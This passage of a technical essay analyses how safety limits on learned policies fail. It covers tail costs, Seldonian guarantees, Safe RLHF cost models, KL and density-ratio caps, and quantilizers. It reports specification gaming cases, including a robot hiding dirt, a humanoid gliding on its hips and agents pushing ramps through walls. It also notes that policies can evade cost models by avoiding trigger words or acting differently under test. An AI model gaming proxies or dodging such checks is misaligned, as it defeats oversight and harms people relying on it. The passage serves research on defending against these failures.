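Even a policy that meets its limit on average cost exactly can be dangerous. A policy with a cost of 1 in every run has an average cost of 1, and so does a policy with a cost of 1,000 in one run out of 1,000 and no cost in the rest. Both meet a limit of 1, so the optimizer picks whichever brings more reward. For example, a delivery company that skips brake inspections saves money on every trip at the risk of a rare but serious crash.

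Conditional value at risk separates the two policies. It is the average cost in the worst α share of runs, where the person setting the limit chooses α. These are its values when α is 1%:

| Policy | Average cost | Average in the worst 1% of runs | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in every run | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 in one run out of 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 in one run out of 1,000 | 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
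| 10,000 in one run out of 10,000 | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |

A limit of 2 on the third column allows the first policy and excludes the others. But the tail figure is itself an average, so it can't distinguish between the last three policies. A limit of 2 also allows an otherwise harmless policy to incur a cost of 1,000 in one run out of 50,000, and a tester who observes 50,000 runs has a 37% chance of never seeing it.

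A limit can also apply to the whole distribution of costs. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes RAD, a method for language models that replaces the limit on average cost with a dominance constraint. In its simplest form, dominance means that costs are no higher at any percentile than those of a comparison distribution. This would rule out trading many small costs for a rare large one. But like a tail limit, it restricts only recorded costs, regardless of who bears them. A robot that takes all its risks on one street can have the same distribution of costs as a robot that spreads them over the city.

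### Limits with a stated confidence

So far, d has limited a policy's true expected cost, which nobody knows. Engineers only have a sample of runs. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, therefore put the requirement on the training algorithm. If D is the data, a(D) is the policy that algorithm a returns, and g is the amount by which a chosen statistic exceeds its limit, the algorithm must satisfy

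Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

with δ set to, say, 5%. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that do this Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novel *Foundation*. A typical one splits the data in two. It uses the first part to choose a candidate policy, then uses the second part to calculate an upper confidence bound on g. If the bound is zero or less, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". The split matters because the candidate may look safe on the first part only because the algorithm selected it for that.

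One test used entrance exams to predict the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students. Standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women, and the average errors for the two groups differed by about 0.3 grade points, according to UMass' *AI Safety*, a website about the research. The Seldonian versions were designed to keep this difference within 0.05 with about 95% probability, and they succeeded. This is again a limit on an average, so opposite errors could cancel out, for example among women in different fields.

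A second test used a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The agent adjusted two settings of a calculator for how much insulin to inject before a meal. Too much insulin causes low blood sugar, which can lead to a coma, and too little causes high blood sugar. Thomas and colleagues allowed at most a 5% chance that a new policy would make low blood sugar more common. A standard algorithm whose reward penalized low blood sugar still often returned policies that made it more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found improvements with one to five months of data.

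Neither the limit nor the 5% guarantee covered high blood sugar, and the new policies often increased the time the patient spent with it. For this patient and these settings, reducing either low or high blood sugar increased the other. When the researchers limited high blood sugar instead, the algorithm returned "No Solution Found" in every trial, because each of the 27 possible solutions either broke the limit or lowered the reward. When they started from worse settings, the algorithm reduced both problems. The increase in high blood sugar may well be a good trade, since low blood sugar is more dangerous, but the reward function determined how much of an increase was acceptable.

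### What the confidence covers

The strength of this approach is that its safety test does not depend on the optimizer's skill, since the result of any search must pass on data the search did not use. But the test covers only the statistic. The earlier bound on harm, d + e, also requires the gap between the statistic and harm to be at most e, and whoever chose the statistic is responsible for that limit.

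The 5% is the share of all possible datasets for which the algorithm returns a policy that breaks the limit. Datasets that lead to "No Solution Found" count as successes, so the guarantee can hold even if every deployed policy breaks the limit. This happens if an optimizer proposes only policies slightly over the limit and the test wrongly accepts 5% of them. The typical violation in this scenario is small, because policies far over the limit usually pass much less often.

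Repeated runs also weaken the guarantee. Thomas and colleagues note that k runs can raise the risk of accepting a bad policy to as much as kδ. With 20 independent attempts and a 5% chance of wrongly accepting each candidate, the chance of accepting at least one bad policy is 64%. Developers with faster optimizers can make more attempts, so they need a smaller δ or a method that accounts for repeated testing.

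Some versions also rely on approximations. Student's t-test, a common way to calculate the upper bound, assumes that the sample average follows a bell curve, which is often untrue when disasters are rare. The policy that incurs a cost of 1,000 in one run out of 1,000 has a 61% chance of incurring no cost in a test of 500 runs. Its estimated average cost and standard error would then both be zero, and it would pass a limit of 0.5. Hoeffding's inequality avoids the assumption but requires a known maximum cost. With a maximum of 1,000, certifying a limit of 0.5 would take about 6 million runs without any cost, although sharper methods need far fewer.

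The guarantee covers only cases drawn from the same distribution as the test data, so it no longer applies if the world changes. Thomas and colleagues left the case of slightly different future data as an open question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025), which applies the method to language models, warns that users may rephrase harmful requests to evade detection, or that such requests may become more common. The guarantee also no longer applies if the measure changes, for instance if someone replaces a sensor or if the policy behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

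*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that Seldonian algorithms are also limited to certifying their own solutions and can't regulate a policy that someone else has already trained.

### Learned measures of harm

No sensor measures the harm in a language model's answers, so Safe RLHF trains one model to predict which answers people find more helpful and a second, the cost model, to predict which answers they find more harmful. It then uses the Lagrangian method to maximize the average helpfulness score while keeping the average cost score at or below zero. Chittepu and colleagues add a Seldonian test. During training, they make the limit stricter by adding a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost, and afterwards they test the result on prompts they had set aside.

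Their guarantee applies to the cost model's scores. In 30 trials with a small language model, every result met the limit, although the researchers had allowed a failure rate of 10%. But it is unclear what a score of zero means, because they train the cost model only on comparisons. The model uses the difference between two answers' scores to predict the probability that people find answer A more harmful than answer B. If A has a cost of 2 and B a cost of −1, the prediction is 95%. It is still 95% if the costs are 7 and 4, but then both answers are above the limit. The comparisons therefore don't determine where zero lies, and we can't infer the rate of harmful answers from the guarantee.

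The original Safe RLHF addresses this by also training the cost model to give positive scores to answers labeled harmful and negative scores to answers labeled harmless. Pandit and colleagues argue that the comparisons can outweigh these labels. Five answers to one prompt yield five labels but ten comparisons, and a harmless answer may end up with a positive cost because the other answers were even more harmless. They also find that the cost model reacts to words rather than meaning. For example, it classified an answer as unsafe even though the answer refused to help a user get into government databases and called social engineering "dangerous and unethical".

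That error only makes a model less useful. The reverse error matters more for safety, because a policy under this limit could learn to give harmful answers that avoid the suspicious words. Wahi's AI judge, which gave higher scores to certain vocabulary, had a similar weakness.

One can test whether a cost limit reduces harm by training a model under the limit and then measuring harm by some other means. Two of these studies come close to doing this. Chittepu and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers from one of their models with answers from Safe RLHF on 100 new prompts. It judged their model's answer more harmless in 46 cases and less harmless in 29, with 25 ties. This is modest evidence that lower cost scores went with less harm, since a split at least that uneven among the 75 decided cases would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

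Pandit and colleagues trained their cost model on absolute labels, and it agreed with human judgments of safety about 92% of the time. Human evaluators preferred the resulting language model's answers in about 60% of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

Both results suggest that the limits did some good. But a comparison between two models doesn't show how often either one does harm. The researchers also didn't report whether the cost model and the independent judges disagreed more as optimization continued. The 92% comes from prompts and answers that Pandit and colleagues had assembled, and a model trained to get low scores may produce more answers like those in the remaining 8%.

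### A cost that equals the gap

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, makes a direct comparison using a simulated robot in a grid of 25 cells, four of which contain dirt. The robot can carry a piece of dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug. A simple sensor counts the cells that do not look dirty, while the true reward counts the pieces that reach the bin. The cost goes up by 1 each time the robot covers dirt, and by 1 if it is still carrying dirt when the episode ends.

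In this world, each piece of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view must be in the bin, under a rug or in the robot's possession. Hence, in every run,

pieces the sensor no longer sees = pieces in the bin + cost

If a hard limit keeps the cost at or below K, the number of pieces in the bin is at least the number the sensor no longer detects, minus K. This is certain, however capable the robot is.

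Osei trained one robot on the sensor alone and another with a penalty of 2 per unit of cost. Both ended with a sensor score of 23 out of a possible 24. The first had covered two pieces and delivered none. The second had covered none, delivered two and was still carrying a third. (A score of 23 means that three pieces had disappeared, so the first robot was probably carrying one too, although Osei's totals for it account for only two.)

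It's unclear how much of the improvement came from the penalty. The second robot also trained for longer, and recordings of honest cleaning made up half of each training batch. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote these recordings, and the robot's true performance fell back toward the first robot's even though the penalty was still in place.

The exact guarantee depends on knowing every way the robot can make dirt disappear. Osei wrote the cost function after specifying the robot's six available actions. If the robot could also push dirt behind the sensor, the sensor score would rise while the cost and the number of pieces in the bin stayed the same. The equation would then be false, and the hard limit would no longer guarantee anything about cleaning.

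### Numbers met in unintended ways

In richer simulations, designers have often overlooked an available action. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised the people who built them. In one, researchers wanted to find as many ways as possible for a simulated humanoid to move forward, and they sorted these by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They assumed a value of zero was impossible. The simulation normally restarted whenever the humanoid's torso dropped below a certain height, but they removed this rule to see what would happen. The humanoid immediately fell over and learned to propel itself with its hips, keeping its torso and hands in the air. Foot contact was close to zero for both feet.

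The researchers were exploring foot contact rather than limiting it, but a limit would have been just as easy to satisfy this way. Suppose an engineer wants a light, bounding run and requires each foot to be on the ground at most 20% of the time. Gliding on the hips easily meets that requirement. The height rule would prevent this, but designers include it to save computing time and make learning more stable. An engineer who removes a rule because it seems unrelated to safety can therefore change what a safety statistic means.

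In another account, two teams of agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable walls, boxes and ramps. At first the space had no boundary, and the hiders learned to grab a wall and run away with it forever. The researchers enclosed the space and penalized agents for leaving it. The teams then developed strategies the researchers had hoped for, such as blocking doorways with boxes and using ramps to climb over walls.

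Later the seekers learned to stand on a box and move it by pushing on themselves, and they rode it to the hiders' shelter. The hiders found they could force a ramp through the outer wall by pushing it into a corner at the right angle. This drew no penalty, because the penalty applied to agents that left the play area and not to ramps.

This resembles the sequence of patches in Yudkowsky's heroin example, but it happened in actual training. Each fix worked against the exploit it targeted, and only after much more training did the agents find the next one, which used a part of the simulation that the fix did not cover. Dharna and colleagues selected their accounts for being surprising, so the accounts don't show how common such sequences are or whether they eventually stop.

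### How the gap changed with capability in 2022

Pan and colleagues provide more systematic evidence, though it is now old. Some of their networks were tiny, and the one they used as a trusted reference in one traffic task had a single layer of four units. They changed the number of parameters by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, depending on the simulation. The results for their nine flawed objectives break down as follows:

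| Simulation | Flawed objectives | True reward fell as networks grew | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Epidemic policy | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Blood sugar control | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Riverraid (video game) | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The evidence on other kinds of capability is much more limited. Pan and colleagues varied training time, the precision of actions and the quality of observations, each in only one simulation. Different kinds of capability could also have different effects. In Riverraid, the objective that failed under longer training did not fail this way when the networks grew. A developer who tested only larger networks would have missed this failure.

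In the epidemic simulation, the harm came entirely from leaving political cost out of the objective, which included public health and the economy. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. They did better than smaller networks on everything the objective measured, but they restricted people's lives before there were visible signs of an outbreak, which Pan and colleagues counted as a political cost.

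Whether such a result counts as harm depends on how the true reward is defined. In the blood sugar simulation, the objective was to reduce a patient's health risk, and larger networks did this better by giving more insulin. Pan and colleagues based the true reward on the expected cost of treatment for a patient who can't easily afford it. They assumed $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, so preventing one visit saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units. The larger networks did worse by that measure, though a patient with good insurance might prefer them.

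Checking in advance whether an objective agrees with the true reward would not have prevented most of these failures. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the two across 30 runs of each network they checked, and it was usually strongly positive, even for networks that had learned to exploit the objective. A strong correlation across one policy's runs means that the objective tracks which of those runs went better, but this doesn't predict what happens when an optimizer switches to a different policy.

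They also tried to detect harmful policies by measuring how far each policy's actions departed from those of a trusted policy. They scored each detector by how often it rated a harmful policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. In the epidemic simulation, a detector based on the average departure scored 45%, while one based on the range between the smallest and largest departures scored 88%. When the traffic objective measured speeds only near the merge, the average scored 75% and the range scored 57%. Every detector tested scored below 60% on at least one task.

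## Limits on how far behavior may move from a trusted baseline

Pan and colleagues compared finished policies with a trusted one to detect harmful behavior. Developers of language models use a similar comparison during training to limit how far a model can move from its starting point. Such a limit doesn't require anyone to describe the harm in advance, but it relies on both the baseline and nearby policies being acceptable. Whether nearby policies are acceptable depends on how the developer measures distance.

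### Why developers limit KL divergence

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Safe RLHF extends, trains a language model to score high with a reward model that predicts people's choices between answers. The reward model learned from ordinary answers, so its scores are less reliable for answers the original model would rarely give. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), the main purpose of the KL term in RLHF is to limit the consequences of these scoring errors.

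For a new model π and an original model π₀, the KL divergence is

KL = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. It is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become. If the new model picks at random from the best 1% of the original's answers, each of those is 100 times as likely as before, and the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

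Developers often subtract a penalty of β times the divergence from the baseline, rather than setting a hard limit, when they compute the reward. They may also adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target, much as the Lagrangian method adjusts its multiplier.

### The overoptimization curves of 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as the divergence grows. Human labels are expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of the labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

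They used two methods. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the original model and returns the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, unrelated to the penalty above. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gold score would peak at a divergence of 6.25 nats and fall back to its starting level at 25 nats. Halving β would move the peak to 25 nats.

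Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, or about 6 nats. It then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 answers, or about 10 nats. Larger proxies led to higher peaks, and the formula's constants changed smoothly with proxy size. More labels also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely did better than chance.

In the experiment's small test of capability, a policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better. Both reached their highest gold score at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This is mild evidence in favor of KL limits, though it comes from two sizes of a very old model family.

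The choice of optimization method mattered more. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to damage it. A limit that stops reinforcement learning near its peak gold score can therefore let best-of-n go far past its own peak, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods have optimized. A developer who switches to a more efficient optimizer may need a tighter limit.

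A KL penalty also did no better than stopping early. It raised the proxy score at a given divergence without measurably improving the gold score, although the researchers suspected this result might depend on their training settings.

Wahi gives an example in which the policy closer to the baseline has the larger average error. The original model gives three worthless answers equally often, and the proxy wrongly gives the second a score of 1. A policy that gives the first answer 70% of the time and splits the rest equally has moved 0.28 nats from the original, and its average error is 0.15. A policy that raises the second answer to 40% at the expense of the third has moved 0.013 nats, and its average error is 0.4.

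### How much data a KL limit needs

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for these curves in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on people's choices without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how large the KL limit should be for a given amount of data. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the baseline chooses answers without regard to reward. They prove that

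gain in true reward ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL limit, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The part about K has a short proof. For any t > 0, a standard inequality about KL divergence gives

t × gain ≤ K + ln E₀[exp(t(R − μ))] = K + t²σ²/2

E₀ is the average under the baseline, and the last step uses the normal distribution. Dividing by t and setting t = √(2K)/σ gives a maximum gain of σ√(2K). A limit of 2 nats allows a gain of at most two standard deviations, and a limit of 8 nats allows at most four.

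The part about data is there because M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers and give the policy no information about the rest. If p is 1, even 300,000 comparisons support a KL limit of only about 13 nats. Doubling the useful KL limit requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and formed up to 300,000 comparisons. Their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. As in 2022, the gold model was a reward model used in place of people, so the experiment can't reveal errors that people would judge differently from the gold model.

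The same proof also limits losses, because a normal distribution is symmetric. Under these assumptions, no policy within K nats of KL divergence from the baseline can lower the average true reward by more than σ√(2K), however skilled or hostile the optimizer is. The proof depends on extreme rewards being as rare as they are in a normal distribution.

### When the proxy's errors have heavy tails

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential function. The average of exp(tR) is then infinite for every t > 0, so the proof above gives no bound. Kwa and colleagues show that this is a real problem, not just a gap in the proof. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error.

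Suppose the error X exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1. A policy could otherwise match the original model but produce errors above 1,000 in 1% of its answers instead of one in a billion. This would raise the average proxy reward by about 15, with a KL divergence from the original model of 0.15 nats. Producing errors above a million in one answer out of 100,000 would raise the average by the same amount, with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If X instead exceeds x with probability e⁻ˣ, producing errors above 1,000 in 1% of answers would raise the average by about 10, with a divergence of almost 10 nats.

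Kwa and colleagues prove that if the original model's proxy reward is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any proxy reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches that reward within that limit. The theorem covers language models, whose reward depends only on the finished text, and does not assume that X and V are independent. If V is light-tailed, its average must approach the baseline's as the divergence shrinks to zero, so the "catastrophe" in the paper's title means only that optimization achieves nothing.

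The consequences are worse if harm itself is heavy-tailed. The same construction, applied to harm, shows that a policy can then cause any amount of expected harm within any positive KL limit. No bound B exists, so the limit does not meet the definition of survival.

With light tails, the outcome can be excellent. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(U/β) and rescales. This factor is exp(V/β) times exp(X/β). If X and V are independent, the second part doesn't affect how V is distributed, so the policy improves V just as if the proxy had no error. Kwa and colleagues conclude that V rises without limit as β falls, provided that nothing caps V and both tails are light. (The factor must also have a finite average, which an exponential tail ensures only when β is large enough.)

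They then examined the tails of the score distributions of two openly available reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked roughly normal. They also searched for strings that the larger reward model would overrate. If 1% of answers used the best string they found, behavior would move about 13 nats from the baseline, and the average reward would rise by only about 0.02. This suggests that these models' scores have light tails, but the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and newer reward models may differ.

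If errors are light-tailed, something else must explain the falling gold scores of 2022. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors are not independent of true value, V. In their example, V follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy makes errors only when V is between −1 and 1, and those errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2. An answer can score 10 by being ten standard deviations better than average, or by being mediocre with an error of around five standard deviations. The second is far more likely, so strict selection finds mediocre answers. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of V as 0, but it is actually 1, because answers with V near 1 need slightly smaller errors to reach the same score. With either limit, V stops improving while the proxy score keeps rising.

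### What each result assumes

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies the same question for an optimizer that keeps only the options with the highest proxy scores. Keeping the top share s of the baseline's options produces a KL divergence from the baseline of exactly ln(1/s) nats, so stricter selection corresponds to a looser KL limit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that errors are independent of the goal.

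| Source | Goal and error | Independent? | Effect of stricter selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| El-Mhamdi and Hoang | both normal | yes | goal keeps rising, but the proxy slowly becomes less informative |
| El-Mhamdi and Hoang | goal between 0 and 1, exponential error | yes | goal levels off |
| El-Mhamdi and Hoang | error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal | yes | among top options, a higher proxy score means a lower goal |
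| Majka and El-Mhamdi | jointly normal, goal varies more than error | no | goal keeps rising |
| Majka and El-Mhamdi | exponential goal, power-law error that is larger when the goal is low | no | goal falls to its minimum |

For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough lower limit on the share of candidates to keep, √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal before selection. The limit is about 48%, or 0.7 nats, for a correlation of 0.9, and 14%, or 2 nats, for a correlation of 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995, which few measures of anything complicated could reach.

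In another constructed case, selection drives the expected value of the goal toward minus infinity. The errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal, but their tails are thickest where the goal is worst. An auditor who checked only the average and variance of the errors would see nothing unusual.

The condition on variances matters in the jointly normal case. Let a and b be the variances of goal and error, and c their covariance. When the optimizer keeps only options with a proxy score above a high threshold m, Majka and El-Mhamdi find that the average goal value is about m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c). With a = 1, b = 9 and c = −2, this is −m/6, so stricter selection lowers the goal value even though both distributions are light-tailed. However, this proxy is already negatively correlated with the goal in ordinary behavior, so a developer could discover the problem before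 optimizing.

In their heavy-tailed example, lighter tails surprisingly reduce the average goal value more. With the smallest possible error set to 1 and a threshold of 100, the average falls from 1 to about 0.0001 when the power law's exponent is 3, and to about 0.000001 when the exponent is 4, which gives a lighter tail. This single constructed example shows that the weight of the tail doesn't by itself determine the outcome, but it doesn't show how real errors behave.

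### A cap on how much likelier anything can become

A different limit gives a guarantee without any assumption about tails. Instead of limiting the average logarithm of the ratio π(y)/π₀(y), a density-ratio cap limits the ratio itself for every outcome:

π(y) ≤ π₀(y)/q for every y

With q = 0.01, no outcome may become more than 100 times likelier than under the baseline. Let H(y) be the harm from outcome y, and suppose it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by H(y) and adding up over all outcomes gives

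Σ π(y)H(y) ≤ (1/q) × Σ π₀(y)H(y)

so the new policy's expected harm is at most 1/q times the baseline's. The optimizer's objective and skill appear nowhere in the argument, so the cap survives with B equal to the baseline's expected harm divided by q. The uniform-error guarantee required a statistic that tracks harm for every available policy. This one requires no measure of harm during optimization, and it covers routes that nobody has thought of.

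Harm must not be negative, because benefits could otherwise offset it in the total. Suppose the baseline causes an expected harm of 100 and an equal benefit, for a total of zero. Multiplying that total by 1/q gives no useful limit, since the optimizer could drop the beneficial outcomes and keep the harmful ones. The cap still limits the expected harm, counted separately, to 100/q.

Best-of-n sampling automatically satisfies a cap that prevents any answer from becoming more than n times as likely as it is under the baseline. It can return an answer only if that answer appears among n draws from the baseline, and the chance of this is at most n times the answer's probability in a single draw.

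### Taylor's quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent that uses this cap, called a quantilizer. It ranks the actions in a baseline, which might be the actions a person would take, by how well they score on its objective. It then picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to the actions' original probabilities. At q = 1 the agent imitates the baseline, and as q approaches zero it picks the highest-scoring action the baseline ever takes.

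MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the proposal with an agent that must make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. Suppose the baseline has 100 equally likely trading plans, one of which would cause a crash with a harm of 1,000. Choosing at random has an expected harm of 10. If the crash plan also earns the most, a maximizer chooses it and causes a harm of 1,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses it one time in ten, for an expected harm of 100, ten times the baseline's.

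Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out Taylor's theorems formally. If hidden effects can only make an action worse than its score, and their expected cost under the baseline is at most k, the quantilizer's true performance is at least

(average score of the top share q) − k/q

Among strategies that use only the baseline's actions, none has a better worst-case guarantee for the same cap. To see how the choice of q matters, suppose the baseline's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and k is 0.5:

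| Share q | Average score | Possible hidden cost | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.5 | 49.5 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 5 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 50 | 49.5 |
| 0.001 | 99.95 | 500 | −400.05 |

Optimization helps a lot at first because the score rises quickly while the hidden harm stays small. But going from the top 10% to the top 1% adds 4.5 points to the score and 45 to the possible harm.

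Carey shows that quantilizing is no longer the best choice under other assumptions. If hidden costs have a known maximum but hidden benefits don't, either imitation or full optimization has a better guarantee. If both are unlimited, only exact imitation has any guarantee.

Carey also trained agents on two simulated control tasks and a pinball game, using recordings of people playing. In all three, full optimization scored well on the stated objective and badly on the true one. Quantilizers did better than full optimization on the true objective, but they clearly beat plain imitation in only one task, and only with q = 0.01. In the other two, they did somewhat worse than imitation. These agents were approximate quantilizers that learned from the best recordings, so the theorems did not cover them exactly.

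### The same event under different limits

Any policy that satisfies a cap of 100 has a KL divergence of at most 4.6 nats, but the reverse is far from true. Suppose an event has a baseline probability of p. The cheapest way to raise it to x, in KL terms, is to scale down everything else equally, which costs

x ln(x/p) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − p))

If p is one in a million, a limit of 4.6 nats allows x to reach 0.38. The cap of 100 keeps x at or below one in 10,000.

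Chi-squared divergence lies between the two. It averages the ratio π(y)/π₀(y) itself, minus 1, over the new policy's behavior. A cap of 100 implies a chi-squared divergence of at most 99. These are the highest probabilities that each limit allows:

| Baseline probability | Cap of 100 | Chi-squared limit of 99 | KL limit of 4.6 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.38 |
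| 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 3,200 | 0.25 |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.18 |

Making the baseline a million times safer also makes the worst policy permitted under the cap a million times safer, but it only roughly halves the danger of the worst policy permitted under the KL limit. This is because the KL limit uses the logarithm of the probability ratio, which rises by only 13.8 when an event becomes a million times more likely.

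Two policies with the same divergence from the baseline can carry very different risks. Best-of-60,000 sampling has a divergence of about 10 nats and raises the probability of a one-in-a-million event to at most 6%. Another policy at 10 nats could raise it to 76%.

Wahi shows that if the proxy's error always lies within a range of width M, K nats of divergence from the baseline can change the average error by at most M√(K/2). When the proxy and true rewards both run from 0 to 1, M is at most 2, so a limit of 0.02 nats keeps the change within 0.2. At 2 nats, the bound is 2, the full width of the range, so it no longer restricts the change.

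### The price of a cap

A cap limits unusually good outcomes as much as unusually bad ones. If the baseline would find a cure for a disease once in a billion attempts, a 100-fold cap allows at most one success in ten million. A quantilizer therefore suits tasks where a very good ordinary solution is enough, but helps little with tasks that require something the baseline almost never does.

For ordinary improvements, however, the cap sacrifices little compared with a KL limit. If the baseline's rewards are normally distributed, the cap allows an average reward 2.67 standard deviations above the baseline mean, which is the average of the top 1%. A KL limit of 4.6 nats allows 3.03. The cap therefore gives up about an eighth of the gain possible under the KL limit, but it lowers the worst-case probability of the one-in-a-million event by a factor of about 3,800.

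The guarantee also depends on the baseline. If the baseline does serious harm once in 1,000 runs, a cap of 100 times the baseline probability allows it in one run out of ten. It takes about 3 million runs without a single case to show with 95% confidence that a type of harm has a probability below one in a million. Human behavior may be a safe baseline in an office but a poor guide to what an agent does with tools that no person has used.

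Developers must also apply the cap to whole runs, because per-step caps multiply. Suppose a harmful plan requires 20 steps, and the baseline takes each of them with probability one half. The baseline completes the plan about once in a million runs (1 in 2²⁰). A policy that always takes the harmful step completes the plan every time, yet it satisfies a cap of 2 at every step because it only doubles the probability of each one.

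Language models choose one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. Suppose a 500-token answer may become at most 100 times as likely as it was under the baseline. If that cap is divided equally among the tokens, no token can become more than 0.93% likelier. Drawing complete answers from the baseline and selecting among them avoids the need for such tight limits on each token. The cap is then a rule about how the system chooses, so an auditor doesn't have to check the ratio for every possible answer, which no finite sample of outputs would allow.

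MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions by assuming a form of independence between costs, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for computing the policy.

### Limiting whole runs with chi-squared divergence

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw and colleagues propose a limit for systems that act over many steps. It restricts how far a policy's occupancy measure, which records how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, can move from the baseline's. For example, an insulin controller might give slightly less insulin than the baseline at every step. Each dose looks almost normal, but over time the patient's blood sugar moves far outside the healthy range. Comparing occupancy measures reveals this change, which comparing single actions would mostly miss.

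They assume that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of r > 0 in the baseline's behavior, and that the new policy never does anything with a baseline probability of zero. If both gains are in baseline standard deviations, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures. With r = 0.8, a divergence of 1 and a proxy gain of 0.9, the true reward must rise by at least 0.375. If the proxy gain is only 0.5, the bound is negative and a loss is possible. The theorem holds for every policy, whatever the optimizer's skill. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no limit on single actions can provide a guarantee of this kind.

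The theorem suggests subtracting a multiple of √χ² from the proxy reward during training. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) explains that this penalty keeps the policy closer to the baseline when the proxy is weakly correlated with the true reward.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested such penalties in the traffic, epidemic and blood sugar simulations that Pan and colleagues had used, and in RLHF. For blood sugar they reversed the roles, with the patient's health as the true reward and a proxy that put the cost of insulin first. These are median true rewards over five training runs, and higher is better:

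| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic | Blood sugar (thousands) | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL on single actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared on single actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as for actions |
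| Chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as for actions |

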